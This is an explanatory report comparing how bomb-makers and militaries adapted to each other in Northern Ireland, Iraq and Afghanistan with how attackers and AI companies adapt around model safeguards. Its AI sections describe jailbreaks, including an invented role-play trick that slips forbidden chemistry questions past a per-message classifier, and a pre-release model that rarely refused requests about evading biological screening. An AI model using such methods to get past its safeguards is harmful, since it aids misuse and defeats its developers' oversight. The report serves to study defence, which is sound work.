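# How fast attackers and AI safeguards adapt to each other, and what the fight against roadside bombs suggests

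## What are the two contests, and what counts as adapting?

Armed groups in Northern Ireland, Iraq and Afghanistan fought much stronger armies with home-made bombs, and for years each side kept changing its methods in response to the other. Companies that offer AI models to the public are now in a similar contest. They build safeguards against misuse, people find ways past them, and the companies fix the weaknesses. The military contest is older and left records of casualties, spending and response times. How much we can learn about AI from those records depends on how alike the two contests are and on what we mean by adapting quickly.

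### Roadside bombs and the work against them

An improvised explosive device (IED) is a home-made or adapted bomb. Bombers often hide it by a road, and a victim, a wire or a radio signal sets it off. The Pentagon created the Joint IED Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) in 2006 to lead its work against these bombs. According to JIEDDO, IEDs appeal to attackers because they cost little, builders need only modest skill and can buy many of the parts commercially, and bombers can strike from a distance and stay nearly anonymous.

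Bombs also help attackers because finding and clearing one only gets soldiers back to where they were that morning, whereas winning a firefight lets them press on against the enemy. Shell (2017) makes this point in *How the IED Won*, drawing on experience as a US Navy bomb-disposal officer in both Iraq and Afghanistan. Even on days when nothing exploded, the threat led troops to drive fast in heavy armoured vehicles or walk slowly behind metal detectors, which made it harder to do their job of protecting the local population. Bombs had political effects before these wars, too. According to Defense News (2016), truck bombings prompted the United States and France to leave Lebanon in 1984, and similar threats drove Israel out of the country's south in 2000.

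Shell attributes 60% of American deaths in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan to IEDs, and similar shares of the wounded. The Congressional Research Service's *Trends in Active-Duty Military Deaths From 2006 Through 2021* (2022) gives lower figures: 48% of 2,189 deaths in Iraq and 45% of 2,016 in Afghanistan. Those are shares of all deaths, including vehicle accidents and suicides. Without the Iraq deaths that enemy action didn't cause, the bombs' share there is about 59%, so the familiar 60% is probably best read as a share of deaths from enemy action.

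American doctrine divided the work against IEDs (counter-IED work, in the military's term) into three lines.

"Defeat the device" covers the bomb itself, and JIEDDO split it into detecting bombs, neutralising them and softening the blast. Ground-penetrating radar and surveillance aircraft help detect bombs. Robots let troops deal with a bomb from a distance, and jammers protect a passing vehicle by transmitting signals that stop a radio signal from setting off the bomb. Armour limits the damage when a bomb explodes, and so do the heavy rollers that a vehicle pushes in front of it to trigger buried bombs early.

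"Attack the network" means pursuing the people who finance, build and plant bombs. General Michael Oates, then JIEDDO's director, gave the reasoning in DVIDS's *General Sees Progress in Counter-IED Fight*, a US military news story: "IEDs don't come up out of the ground like mushrooms". If an army deals only with the bombs it encounters, the people behind them can keep planting more. Much of this work relied on forensic exploitation, the examination of recovered bombs to learn how they work and who made them. Fingerprints, DNA and tool marks could link a device to a person, and investigators could trace its parts to a supplier. According to JIEDDO, the same examination also produced warnings for troops and identified threats for engineers to test against.

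"Train the force" covers the soldiers. Before leaving home, units practised on mock-ups of the ground they would patrol. According to JIEDDO's *Train the Force*, trainers also debriefed the staffs of deployed brigades after 90 days, in the middle of the tour and after their return, so that the next units would train against current bombs.

### AI models and their safeguards

The AI models in this report are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks using other programs as tools. A company deploys a model by making it available to users, usually through a website, an app or an interface for programmers. The model normally keeps running on computers that the company controls, so the company can inspect incoming requests and change the system whenever it likes.

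Some abilities of a capable model would help a criminal as much as a scientist or an engineer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. People who defend those systems want the same ability. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop the misuse of a deployed model, and a good one must not interfere with the defenders' work.

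Companies stack several kinds of safeguard:

- Refusal training changes the model itself. The company trains it to decline certain requests.
- Safety classifiers are separate automated systems around the model that block requests or answers they judge harmful. OpenAI's image generator has a simple arrangement of this kind: one check on the user's text and pictures before generation starts, and another on the finished image before the user sees it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, a 2026 paper, describes newer designs for text.
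- Monitoring after the fact looks for patterns in past traffic, and the company can then ban an account. It can also keep the account and tighten the rules for it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users whom the company has flagged as high-risk.
- Access limits keep the most dangerous abilities for a smaller group. OpenAI at first opened Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions only to selected testers.

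*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) surveys text classifiers, including some that assess a whole conversation. Checking only single messages could miss a harmful request that a user has spread over several turns. Some also work in stages and add probes, small detectors that pick up signs of trouble in the model's internal activity. This design improves protection and lowers the running cost.

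Developers stack safeguards because any one layer may fail. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, found such a failure in a later OpenAI model before its release. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with its biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. Versions with the full set of production safeguards refused the same requests throughout. The added safeguards made up for the model's own failure to refuse, which a tester who saw only the finished product would have missed.

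Safeguards can hinder ordinary users by blocking harmless requests, an error called a false positive. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work on defending computer systems.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak might work on one question and fail on the next, so the attacker has to start again each time. A universal jailbreak works on a given model across a wide range of forbidden requests. It is more serious because a person with a long harmful project needs many answers, and because one skilled attacker can pass the technique to many unskilled ones. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, records universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested, though the effort they took varied enormously.

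Protection also varies by subject. Some classifiers cover only one category, such as biological weapons, and the UK AI Security Institute often found it much easier to break the same model's safeguards on other topics. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are harder to protect. A user can cheaply remove the refusal training and run the model without classifiers, and the maker can't repair copies already on other people's computers.

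Attackers differ in their motives and in what they do with their findings. Hobbyists attack for the challenge or the reputation, and some publish what they find. Paid testers attack with the company's permission, which the industry calls red-teaming, and report the flaws so that the company can fix them. Criminals want help they can use, and they need not be skilled themselves. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release, describes underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools for cyberattacks. States have the resources for long campaigns and a strong reason to keep a working jailbreak secret. Who finds a technique first therefore affects whether the company can fix the flaw before someone uses it to do harm.

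### Five steps of adapting

To adapt, a side has to notice the other side's new move, understand how it works, build an answer, spread the answer to everyone exposed, and check that it works. The cycle time is the time from the new move to a working answer in the field.

In an invented wartime case, a group starts to trigger its bombs with a radio signal that the army's jammers do not cover. Patrols report explosions near vehicles whose jammers were switched on, and after 15 days someone at headquarters sees the pattern. Technicians take another 10 days to recover an unexploded bomb and identify the signal. Engineers then need 30 days to change the jammer. Installing the change in every vehicle in the country and teaching the crews to use it takes 90 days. Analysts then spend 15 days comparing attacks before and after the change to learn whether the new jammer stops the bombs and whether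 the group has already switched to something else.

The total is 160 days. If the engineers worked twice as fast, the army would save 15 days, less than a tenth of the total. Most of the delay in this example is in the spreading, so a better laboratory would hardly help. If a new jammer is still sitting in a depot, the army has invented something but has not yet adapted.

In an invented AI example, users discover that a certain style of role-play gets a model to answer forbidden chemistry questions. After 20 days, the company's monitoring picks up a cluster of odd conversations. Staff reproduce the trick within a day and find that it works on many topics, because the classifier was checking each message separately. They retrain the classifier in four days and take one more day to put it on the company's servers, which covers every user of the hosted model. They then spend two days testing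 it on the original trick, on variations of the trick, and on a large set of harmless requests to see how many it blocks by mistake.

This loop takes 28 days, and for the first 20 nobody at the company knew there was a problem. The checking is also easy to get wrong. A patch, meaning a change that closes a known hole, may block the exact wording somebody reported but let a paraphrase through. It may also reopen an older hole, which is why OpenAI tests new models with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

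The days in both examples are made up, but real loops can be just as lopsided. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30, 2026 and received updated versions of the model on November 6. After the repair, the version without classifiers refused every request on the test. The steps after noticing took a week, but an invited tester had noticed the gap, and the public did not yet have the model. That week is weak evidence of how long OpenAI would take to spot a criminal who had found the same gap.

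Attackers go through the loop as well. A bomb-maker whose bombs stop going off has to find out why, change the design and teach the others. Someone whose prompt stops working has to find a new one. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the particular defence it faces, and a defence that has faced only old attacks has not been tested much.

### Three meanings of "faster"

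Saying that one side adapts faster can mean that it has a shorter cycle time, that each of its moves takes fewer resources, or that it gets better results over the whole contest. People easily confuse these meanings, and a side can be ahead in one sense while behind in another.

Defenders can shorten their cycle time and still be just as exposed. Suppose attackers bring out a new trick every 20 days and defenders need 10 days to answer each one, so the defenders are exposed half the time. If they cut their response to 5 days but the attackers speed up to a new trick every 10 days, the defenders are still exposed half the time. They might do better by going slower. If they spent 20 days on a fix so broad that attackers could bring out a new trick only every 60 days, they would be exposed a third of the time.

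The war in Iraq is the standard example for comparing costs. By Shell's figures, armour, jammers and other protection raised the number of IED attacks it took to cause one casualty from five to 20, a real gain for soldiers. But Shell also compares a $265 bomb with the $525,000 armoured vehicle it could disable. Twenty such bombs cost $5,300, about 1% of the price of the vehicle. The comparison somewhat overstates the attackers' advantage because a bomb's price leaves out the danger to the people who plant it, which raids on the network increased, but that danger would have to be very great to close such a large gap.

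In the AI contest, attackers mostly spend skilled time. The company pays for staff and for the computing its classifiers use, and false positives block its customers' legitimate requests. A hasty patch can have a short cycle time and still burden customers heavily if it keeps blocking honest chemists long after attackers have stopped using the jailbreak.

Results are what each side wanted from the contest. JIEDDO's mission was to defeat IEDs "as weapons of strategic influence", which its former director Thomas Metz took to mean making them so costly and risky that insurgents would turn to something else. An army can build good countermeasures quickly and still miss a goal like that. It can also have trouble telling whether it has succeeded. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2012), an audit for Congress, found that the Pentagon had never turned the mission into goals specific enough to measure.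 Results can also improve for reasons other than adaptation. Coalition casualties from IEDs in Afghanistan fell after Afghan forces took the lead, as Shell notes, while attacks on the Afghans rose.

The result that matters for AI safeguards is how much harm people do with a model's help that they could not have done without it. Counting successful jailbreaks measures this poorly, because a model may comply with a harmful request but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice cannot use. The UK AI Security Institute does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. It argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used models delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to get, giving governments and others time to prepare. If that is right, a company's safeguards could do some good even if expert testers broke them every time, provided each break took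 long enough.

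## How quickly did bomb-makers and defenders answer each other?

Officers who fought roadside bombs in Iraq often said insurgents changed their methods in days or weeks while the American military took months. Some exchanges with known dates fit that account. In others, the defenders answered quickly and many bomb-makers were slow to respond. Hardly any dates are public for Northern Ireland, where armies first jammed such bombs on any scale.

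### Northern Ireland

The Provisional Irish Republican Army (PIRA) fought British rule in Northern Ireland, and by the 1970s some of its bombs were radio-controlled. The British Army's early equipment sent out signals meant to set off these bombs before their targets arrived, which was dangerous in towns. Later equipment jammed the trigger signal. *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), by Brian Jackson and eight colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, describes a step-by-step race in which PIRA changed the frequencies and coding of its signals and tried different kinds of trigger. The group also went back to command wires, which run from the bomb to the person who sets it off, and turned to sniping partly in response to the jamming.

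The study doesn't date these steps, so it doesn't show how long each cycle took. According to Covert History (2025), an Irish history website, the army's jammers worked only when the army knew the codes the bombers were using. If so, each change of code left soldiers exposed until the army learned the new one, but the published accounts don't record how long that took.

The government told Parliament that PIRA had used 20 bombs believed to be radio-controlled in 1978 and seven more by 19 June 1979 (Hansard, 1979). That is one every two to four weeks, few enough for specialists to study each one closely. Insurgents in Iraq later used hundreds a month.

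### A 45-day answer in Afghanistan

Most of the dates for Afghanistan and Iraq come from Rick Atkinson's *Left of Boom* (2007), a Washington Post series based on more than 140 interviews, most of them anonymous.

American troops in Afghanistan began encountering radio-controlled bombs in the late summer of 2002. Special operations units and the Secret Service had a few powerful mobile jammers, but ordinary patrols had none. The Navy had an older family of jammers, built to protect ships from bombs hidden in foreign docks, and had stored some of them in a warehouse as obsolete. Navy specialists reconfigured one, called it Acorn, and matched it to the trigger in the bombs that troops had captured. Several dozen Acorns arrived in November 2002, 45 days after the first request.

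A retired Navy captain told Atkinson that the Navy had expected Acorn to last six months before the bombers worked it out, but the force in Afghanistan was still using it five years later. The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm* (2011), which summarises an article by the journalist Noah Shachtman, reports instead that bombers soon learned to switch frequencies. Both accounts can be true. Atkinson (2007), in *You can't armor your way out of this problem*, the third part of the series, reports that in early 2006 Acorn still worked against newer versions of the original trigger, but that troops needed other jammers against other radio-controlled bombs. So some bomb-makers switched, while others kept using a trigger that the Americans had been able to jam for more than three years, perhaps because it still worked well enough against vehicles that had no jammer.

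### Radio bombs in Iraq

Army engineers made their own jammer, Warlock Green, from a system designed to make incoming artillery shells explode early. Five reached Kuwait in time for the March 2003 invasion of Iraq, because planners feared Iraqi forces had wired the oil wells with radio-controlled charges. The Iraqis hadn't, but radio-controlled roadside bombs appeared that summer. Most used weak, short-range transmitters.

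The number of jammers grew slowly at first. By late summer 2003 the Army had deployed almost 100 Warlocks. More than 500 mobile jammers of various kinds had reached Iraq by the following spring, and 4,200 portable ones were there by the summer of 2005. From mid-2004 the deliveries included models designed to jam low-power transmitters. These models worked, and Atkinson reports that low-power devices fell from a substantial majority of radio-controlled bombs in June 2004 to about 6% a year later.

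Bomb-makers responded with stronger transmitters, which many of the jammers couldn't block. Atkinson says only that they adapted quickly, but *Buying Regs Gumming Up IED Fight* (2005), a Military.com news item, lets us estimate the longest they could have taken to get round one model. The Army ordered 845 of these jammers from a small company, TMC Design, in the summer of 2004. By March 2005 insurgents had found a way round them and the company was offering an upgrade. The insurgents therefore took about nine months at most from the order, and less from the day the jammers reached the troops.

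The defenders' next response came quickly but targeted an outdated threat. Congress pushed for a jammer that soldiers could carry on foot, and the first of 10,000 came off the production line in July 2005, barely a month after the order. Troops in Iraq were using the device, called Warlock Blue, by August. Engineers had designed it to counter weak transmitters, which by then had nearly disappeared and, according to Atkinson, had never posed much danger to troops on foot.

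A better answer took far longer to arrive. In late spring 2004 the Pentagon's IED task force settled on a plan for a single powerful jammer to cover as much of the radio spectrum as possible. The contract for the jammer, called Duke, came in June 2005. The maker finished the first one in November, and after more adjustments and tests the first Dukes went overseas in February 2006. They did so badly in Baghdad's crowded airwaves that officials considered replacing them with Chameleon, a rival jammer the Marines had bought.

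Around the same time, every new frequency that insurgents used started a second, slower cycle. An Army intelligence officer logged the frequency in an enormous spreadsheet, and a Navy engineer compared it with the 14 kinds of jammer in use. Specialists in the United States recommended new settings, which the military e-mailed to units across Iraq so that the jammers could be reprogrammed. Atkinson reports that this process took weeks, and by the end of it the spreadsheet held new frequencies.

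The turning point came in 2006. In April the Navy sent 33 electronic-warfare specialists to Baghdad, followed by hundreds more, to help units set up and use the jammers they already had. By that summer radio-controlled bombs were less than half of all IEDs in Iraq, and by the autumn of 2007 they were a tenth. By then the share set off by command wire had risen to 40%, and bombs set off by the victim's weight or movement made up more than a quarter.

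### Decoys, armour and buried charges

Some bombs never depended on a radio signal. The first confirmed explosively formed penetrator in Iraq, a type of armour-piercing roadside bomb, appeared in Basra on 15 May 2004. A heat sensor usually set these bombs off when a vehicle passed, so jammers didn't work against them. Hezbollah had used the same type against Israeli troops in Lebanon by 1997. Atkinson reports that an Israeli colonel had repeatedly warned the Americans to expect it, but they paid little attention until it arrived.

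Soldiers found an answer before the laboratories did. One hung a glowing toaster from a pole in front of his vehicle. A more practical version, called Rhino, held a heated metal box about ten feet ahead of the vehicle so that the bomb would fire at the box. Atkinson doesn't say when the first Rhinos entered service, but places them after the summer of 2005, more than a year after the Basra bomb. Within four to six weeks, insurgents had begun to aim their bombs to hit the vehicle behind the decoy. Rhino II had a pole that troops could lengthen or shorten, which made the distance harder to predict. Atkinson doesn't date its introduction either, but more than 13,000 existed by the autumn of 2007.

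The exchange over armour is harder to time because the two sides' moves overlapped. In 2003 American forces had 235 factory-armoured Humvees, the standard light vehicle, in the theatre. By January 2005 the regional commander had agreed that no unarmoured vehicle should leave a secure base in Iraq. On 3 August 2005 a large bomb buried under the road near Haditha destroyed a 26-ton armoured carrier and killed 14 Marines. Over the next year such attacks in the Marines' sector rose from a few a month to about four a day.

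A large bomb wrecked a 70-ton tank in October 2003, when most Humvees still had no armour. Insurgents could therefore defeat heavy vehicles before Haditha, so that attack doesn't show that they developed a new ability in response to better armour. They probably just needed to use that ability more often as armour improved.

The Americans responded to the buried bombs with heavy vehicles whose V-shaped hulls deflect a blast from below. By June 2008, almost three years after Haditha, about 7,000 had reached Iraq, according to the trade magazine Microwave Journal (2008). Pentagon officials conceded that very large buried charges and armour-piercing bombs could still defeat the vehicles.

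In Afghanistan, insurgents relied heavily on bombs made of wood and fertiliser that exploded when someone stepped on or drove over them. Jammers are useless against such bombs, and metal detectors have little to find. The bombs may not have been a response to any countermeasure, since The Wilson Quarterly reports that they remained the preferred weapon there. The Americans turned to more surveillance and intelligence work, but the magazine doesn't report how long either side took to act.

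| Exchange | Time to defenders' answer | Time to attackers' next answer | Who gave the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio bombs and jammers, Northern Ireland, from the 1970s | No dates | No dates | RAND lists the steps only |
| Radio bombs and Acorn, Afghanistan, 2002 | 45 days to first deliveries | "Soon" for some bombers; others kept the same trigger for over three years | Atkinson; The Wilson Quarterly |
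| Low-power radio bombs, Iraq, from summer 2003 | About a year to purpose-built jammers, two years to near-elimination | Nine months at most, for one jammer | Calculated from dates in Atkinson and *Buying Regs Gumming Up IED Fight* |
| Stronger radio bombs and Duke, Iraq, by March 2005 | About 11 months to first deployment, longer to work well | No date; wires and pressure triggers already existed | Calculated from dates in Atkinson and *Buying Regs Gumming Up IED Fight* |
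| Armour-piercing bombs and Rhino, Iraq, from May 2004 | More than a year; exact date missing | Four to six weeks | Atkinson |
| Changed aim and Rhino II | No date | No date | Atkinson |
| Buried bombs and V-hulled vehicles, Iraq, from August 2005 | Almost three years to about 7,000 vehicles | No date | Calculated from dates in Atkinson and Microwave Journal |
| Low-metal pressure bombs, Afghanistan | No date | No date | The Wilson Quarterly describes them without timing |

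### Where the time went

Invention was rarely the slow part. Acorn was one fast project, and in another, a firm in New Mexico built 13 prototype vehicle jammers in six weeks. In both projects, the engineers adapted existing technology and targeted a known signal.

Weeks could pass before engineers began working on a defence against a new bomb. American forces sent captured armour-piercing bombs to specialists in Virginia, and Atkinson reports that one shipment waited for weeks because explosives are difficult to transport and the aircraft needed permission to fly over other countries.

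Decisions and contracts took up more time. About 20 months passed between the plan for Duke and its first deployment, and the Army didn't sign the contract until about a year into that period. When TMC Design offered its upgrade, the Army was interested but took two months to invite the company to a laboratory to prove that the upgrade worked.

Production lagged behind demand. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2004), a short piece on a military news site, reported that the Army had received 132 Warlocks in the summer of 2004 and wanted another thousand, which would not start arriving until 2005. By March 2005, according to *Army Snaps Up Jammers* (2005), the Army was buying more than 8,000.

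Jammers often protected nobody even after they were delivered. Troops fitted one Acorn jammer to a water truck that reportedly never left its base. In Iraq, some jammers blocked the troops' own radios, so soldiers had to choose between jamming and talking, and some left the devices in their shipping containers. Others switched them on and wrongly believed they were safe. A senior officer told Atkinson that some investigations of fatal attacks had found triggers that proper jamming could have stopped. By the definition of cycle time used earlier, the defenders in those cases had a countermeasure but hadn't yet adapted.

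In *The Enduring IED Problem*, Tranchemontagne (2016), a retired Navy bomb-disposal officer, recalls that American forces went to war in 2001 without a doctrine for countering IEDs and had to work one out as they went. The Army had also let most of its skill in electronic warfare lapse after the Cold War. Once the Navy's specialists arrived in 2006, they quickly made a difference without any new invention, which suggests that much of the equipment had been underperforming because soldiers lacked the know-how to use it well.

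Defenders were weakest at checking whether their countermeasures worked. When a radio-controlled bomb failed to explode, troops couldn't tell whether the jammer had stopped it or the bomb was faulty. A review of 70 countermeasures found that only half had been tested in the United States before shipping and fewer than a third were evaluated at all in the war zone.

### Four kinds of response

RAND used case studies of PIRA and of Palestinian, South-East Asian and Sri Lankan groups to sort armed groups' responses to a new defence into four strategies. A group can change its practices, change its technology, avoid the defence or attack it. Some responses fit more than one strategy.

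Changing practices means using the same weapons differently. In August 2004 the Pentagon began to watch a 20-kilometre stretch of Iraqi road with satellites, spy planes and drones, expecting to catch bombers during the hours or days they had needed to prepare an ambush. Analysts later concluded that cells in the area had shifted in late summer to planting bombs in two hours or less. The operation ran until mid-November, and an Air Force officer told Atkinson that he couldn't say aerial surveillance had found any of the 44 bombs that turned up. The response to Rhino was also close to a change of practice, since it required a different aim and little or no new equipment. That probably explains why it took only weeks.

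PIRA's new frequencies and codes were changes of technology, as were the move to stronger transmitters in Iraq and PIRA's use of mortars against police stations that walls and cordons had made hard to reach with a bomb. Such changes need parts, skill and testing, and a group has to teach them to its members. In the few cases where both kinds of change have dates, changes of technology generally took longer than changes of practice.

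Attackers can avoid a defence almost at once by striking where or when it is absent, because they only have to notice the gap. When the authorities closed the centre of Belfast to most traffic, PIRA sometimes set off its car bombs as near to the closed area as it could get. On the watched road in Iraq, bad weather grounded the aircraft for two days, and six attacks followed.

Attackers can turn a defence against the people who use it. PIRA made hoax calls to a police tip line to lure officers into ambushes, and many soldiers came to distrust the line, according to one of the group's early leaders. He also claimed that PIRA could locate soldiers by the signals their countermeasures gave off, though RAND treats that as an allegation. In Iraq, insurgents set lures and booby traps for troops who came to investigate.

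The four types help explain why estimates of how quickly insurgents adapted vary so much. An officer who says the enemy changed in days probably means a new hiding place or a new ambush, whereas designing and spreading a new trigger takes much more work.

### Did insurgents always adapt faster?

Many people close to the fight thought the bomb-makers adapted faster. A retired lieutenant colonel from the IED task force told Atkinson that the enemy could change "in hours, or days" and that the Americans needed to do so at least within weeks. An unnamed source in Microwave Journal said insurgents shifted "in weeks, where it took us months to adjust". A defence executive quoted by The Wilson Quarterly said the insurgents had outpaced every countermeasure, especially Warlock.

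Defenders were probably more likely to notice the insurgents' speed than their own successes. Troops could hardly miss a bomb that got through, but as Atkinson points out, those protected by a working jammer had no way of knowing that anyone had tried to blow them up.

People also tend to time the insurgents to the first bomb with a new feature, but the military to the point when thousands of vehicles carry its answer. If both are timed to first appearance, Acorn's 45 days is about as fast as the four to six weeks that insurgents took to get round Rhino. The insurgents look slower too when the measure is spread, since weak transmitters took about a year to go from most of Iraq's radio-controlled bombs to a small remainder. That year partly reflects how slowly the jammers arrived, because a bomb-maker whose bombs still worked had no reason to change.

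Insurgents learned at once when a bomb failed, and they could often fall back on a trigger they already knew how to make. An executive at a jammer manufacturer compared switching triggers to taking another one out of the closet. A cell of five to ten people also needed no contract or test range. These advantages support the claim that insurgents were usually quicker to make the next small change, but not that they always adapted faster.

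Over four years, the defenders largely won the contest over radio. Shachtman (2011), in *The Secret History of Iraq's Invisible War*, concludes that jammers "eventually robbed" the insurgency of the remote-controlled bomb. His article grew out of an offer from ITT, a defence contractor that had bought the maker of Warlock, so ITT had an interest in that conclusion. But Atkinson's earlier figures suggest the same. Total IED incidents roughly doubled between January 2006 and 2007, but if the radio-controlled share fell from 45% to 10% during that rise, the number of such bombs still fell by more than half.

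Atkinson counts 20,781 attacks in the first seven months of 2007, which is hard to reconcile with Shachtman's larger claim that IEDs of all kinds "had become relics" across much of Iraq by that summer.

The American strategy was to make insurgents change triggers and put them "back on the wire", because a wire is easier to find than a radio signal and leads to someone nearby whom troops can capture or kill. A bomber who has to lay a wire and wait at the end of it takes that risk even if the bomb works. StrategyPage had predicted this shift in October 2004, and its *Electronic Weapons* (2011) argued that successive jammers had made roadside bombs harder and more dangerous to use.

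How much the bomber lost is less certain. Thin wires were hard to spot from the air, especially when lightly buried, and the scrap wire littering Iraq's roadsides caused false alarms. Pressure triggers weakened the strategy further, since the bomber can be miles away when the bomb explodes, though he can't choose the victim. A forced change can also make attacks more destructive. When barriers kept PIRA's vehicles away from their targets, the group built larger bombs, and one aimed at a police forensic laboratory damaged several hundred nearby homes.

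## What do the attack and casualty data show about who gained?

Jamming largely defeated radio-controlled bombs in Iraq, but insurgents had other triggers, so its success doesn't show that troops became safer. Officers and researchers have studied attack and casualty records to find out, but their results differ, partly because they count different things.

### Bombs per casualty

By Shell's figures, troops in both wars found and cleared about 40% of bombs in the earliest months and 60% by the end of 2011. But attacks per casualty rose only in Iraq, from five to 20. In Afghanistan they fell from 14 to 11 through 2010, which means the average attack became more dangerous. *Defeating the IED* (Carr, 2011), by a Marine major who had worked against IEDs in Iraq, suggests one reason is that most of the technology troops used in Iraq depended on vehicles, which were less useful on Afghanistan's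 rough terrain.

Shell adds that bombs got cheaper during the wars, while armour, jammers and mine detectors got more expensive.

Shell's ratios are hard to reconcile with other published totals. *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, gives totals through 2010 of about 86,000 bombs that exploded or that troops found in Iraq, and at least 21,000 in Afghanistan. Carr reports that by 2010 IEDs had killed or wounded 23,779 Americans in Iraq and 6,441 in Afghanistan. That works out to fewer than four bombs per casualty in each country, below even the lowest of Shell's figures. Shell doesn't define "attack" or "casualty". He may have left out lighter wounds, or counted an explosion that hurt five soldiers only once. The direction of his ratios is therefore more informative than their size.

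Other ratios use different definitions. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2018) uses declassified military records from Afghanistan. Averages in the online *Appendix for Insurgent Learning* show that about 30% of explosions that hit the American-led Coalition killed or wounded someone, compared with 55% of those that hit Afghan forces. Trebbi later used a broader measure in *Quantitative Approaches to Violence, Small Wars, and Insurgencies*, a summary for the American economics research organisation NBER, and reported that about 23% of IEDs damaged property or hurt someone.

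| Ratio | Iraq | Afghanistan | Who gave the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per casualty | 5, rising to 20 | 14, falling to 11 | Shell |
| Bombs exploded or found, per American killed or wounded by one | About 3.6 | About 3.3 | Calculated from The Monkey Cage and Carr |
| Bombs exploded or found, per bomb attack that killed a soldier | About 72 | About 48 | Calculated from The Monkey Cage |
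| Explosions against the Coalition, per explosion that killed or wounded someone | No figure | About 3.4 | Calculated from *Appendix for Insurgent Learning* |
| Explosions against Afghan forces, per explosion that killed or wounded someone | No figure | About 1.8 | Calculated from *Appendix for Insurgent Learning* |
| Bombs per bomb that damaged property or hurt someone | No figure | About 4.3 | Calculated from NBER |

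The 48 and the 3.4 for Afghanistan can both be right, because the 48 includes bombs that troops found in time and counts only attacks that killed someone, while the 3.4 covers only bombs that went off and also counts the wounded.

Carr's more basic objection to bombs per casualty is that the ratio ignores the number of bombs. Monthly IED incidents in Iraq rose from 22 in June 2003 to more than 600 a year later and more than 2,000 by June 2006. If attacks rose from 600 to 2,000 a month while attacks per casualty rose from five to 20, each attack would be a quarter as effective, but monthly casualties would fall only from 120 to 100.

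### The Afghan records

Trebbi and colleagues had far more detailed data than anyone before them. Their records cover 94,679 IED events in Afghanistan from January 2006 to November 2014: 36,681 explosions, 43,420 planted bombs that troops found and cleared, and 14,578 discoveries of stored bombs or weapons.

To judge how well the bombs worked, they measured how often bombs exploded before troops got to them, and how often an explosion killed someone or wounded them too badly to return to duty immediately. They then estimated how each rate changed over the nine years, adjusting for location and season, since many fighters left the country each winter.

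Neither rate improved for the Coalition. One statistical model showed no significant trend in the share of bombs that exploded, and another showed a slight rise, equivalent to a change from 37% to 40%. The probability that an explosion would hurt Coalition troops also stayed about the same. If it had been 30% in 2006, it would have reached 32.5% by 2014 under the estimated trend, a change too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Explosions became more harmful over time for the Afghan police and for Afghan army units working without Coalition support.

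The overall casualty rate per explosion climbed to about 75% in the later years, mostly because of a change in who was being hit. As Coalition troops withdrew, more of the explosions struck Afghans, who generally travelled in ordinary pickup trucks. A rate that combines all the targets therefore exaggerates how much deadlier the bombs became.

These results seem to conflict with Shell's figures, in which the share of bombs found and cleared rose from 40% to 60%. About 61% of the bombs in the Afghan records never exploded, if stored bombs count as found, which is close to Shell's later figure. But the records show no improvement after 2006, so either the gain came before then, when there were far fewer bombs, or Shell counted differently.

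Trebbi and colleagues conclude that the insurgents learned about as fast as the Coalition did, and far more cheaply. Defensive equipment improved greatly over those years, and some of it clearly worked at first. One Canadian armoured vehicle could withstand a single anti-tank mine, but the Taliban then began stacking several together. If results didn't improve despite the better equipment, the bombers must have improved too.

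The paper acknowledges that this argument is indirect. The researchers tried for more than two years to get records of the countermeasures declassified but failed, so they couldn't compare places that had a device with places that didn't. The same flat line could mean that much of the equipment was a poor investment from the start. Changes in how soldiers moved could also have hidden a real gain. Shell notes that the surge of American troops into Afghanistan required more foot patrols, and the statistical models don't separate soldiers on foot from those in armoured vehicles. Explosions could have become less dangerous for people in vehicles while the overall rate stayed level.

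The paper also roughly estimates what the spending bought. It assumes that, without the new equipment, explosions would have become more harmful to the Coalition at the same rate as they did for the Afghan police, whose equipment hardly changed. On that assumption, the Coalition avoided 849 attacks that would have caused casualties. The researchers put spending at $80 billion or more, or about $94 million per attack avoided. They value each casualty at $10 million, a figure economists use for preventing a death, and estimate that the benefit was worth 10% to 15% of the money spent.

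The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It values preventing an injury as highly as preventing a death, which makes the spending look better. But it leaves out any bombs that the equipment stopped from exploding, which makes the spending look worse. The $80 billion may also include equipment that protected troops in Iraq, which would have the same effect. The authors call the figures conjectures.

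### A formula for the time between fatal days

A team led by the physicist Neil Johnson and funded by JIEDDO studied the attackers' side of the contest by measuring the time between deadly attacks. The team published the result in *Science* as *Pattern in Escalations in Insurgent and Terrorist Activity* (Johnson, Carran and colleagues, 2011). Their draft *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011) sets out the reasoning at length.

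They took each province of Afghanistan and Iraq separately and listed its "fatal days", meaning days on which hostile action killed at least one Coalition soldier. The time between the first two fatal days is τ_1, the time between the second and third is τ_2, and so on. The gaps roughly followed this formula:

τ_n = τ_1 · n^(−b)

The exponent b is the rate of escalation. The gaps shrink if b is positive, stay the same length if it is zero, and grow if it is negative.

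Suppose the first gap in a province is 100 days. With b = 1, the tenth gap is 100 divided by 10, or 10 days. With b = 0.5, it is 100 divided by the square root of 10, or about 32 days. The first ten gaps together take about 293 days with b = 1 and 502 days with b = 0.5, compared with 1,000 days if the gaps don't shrink.

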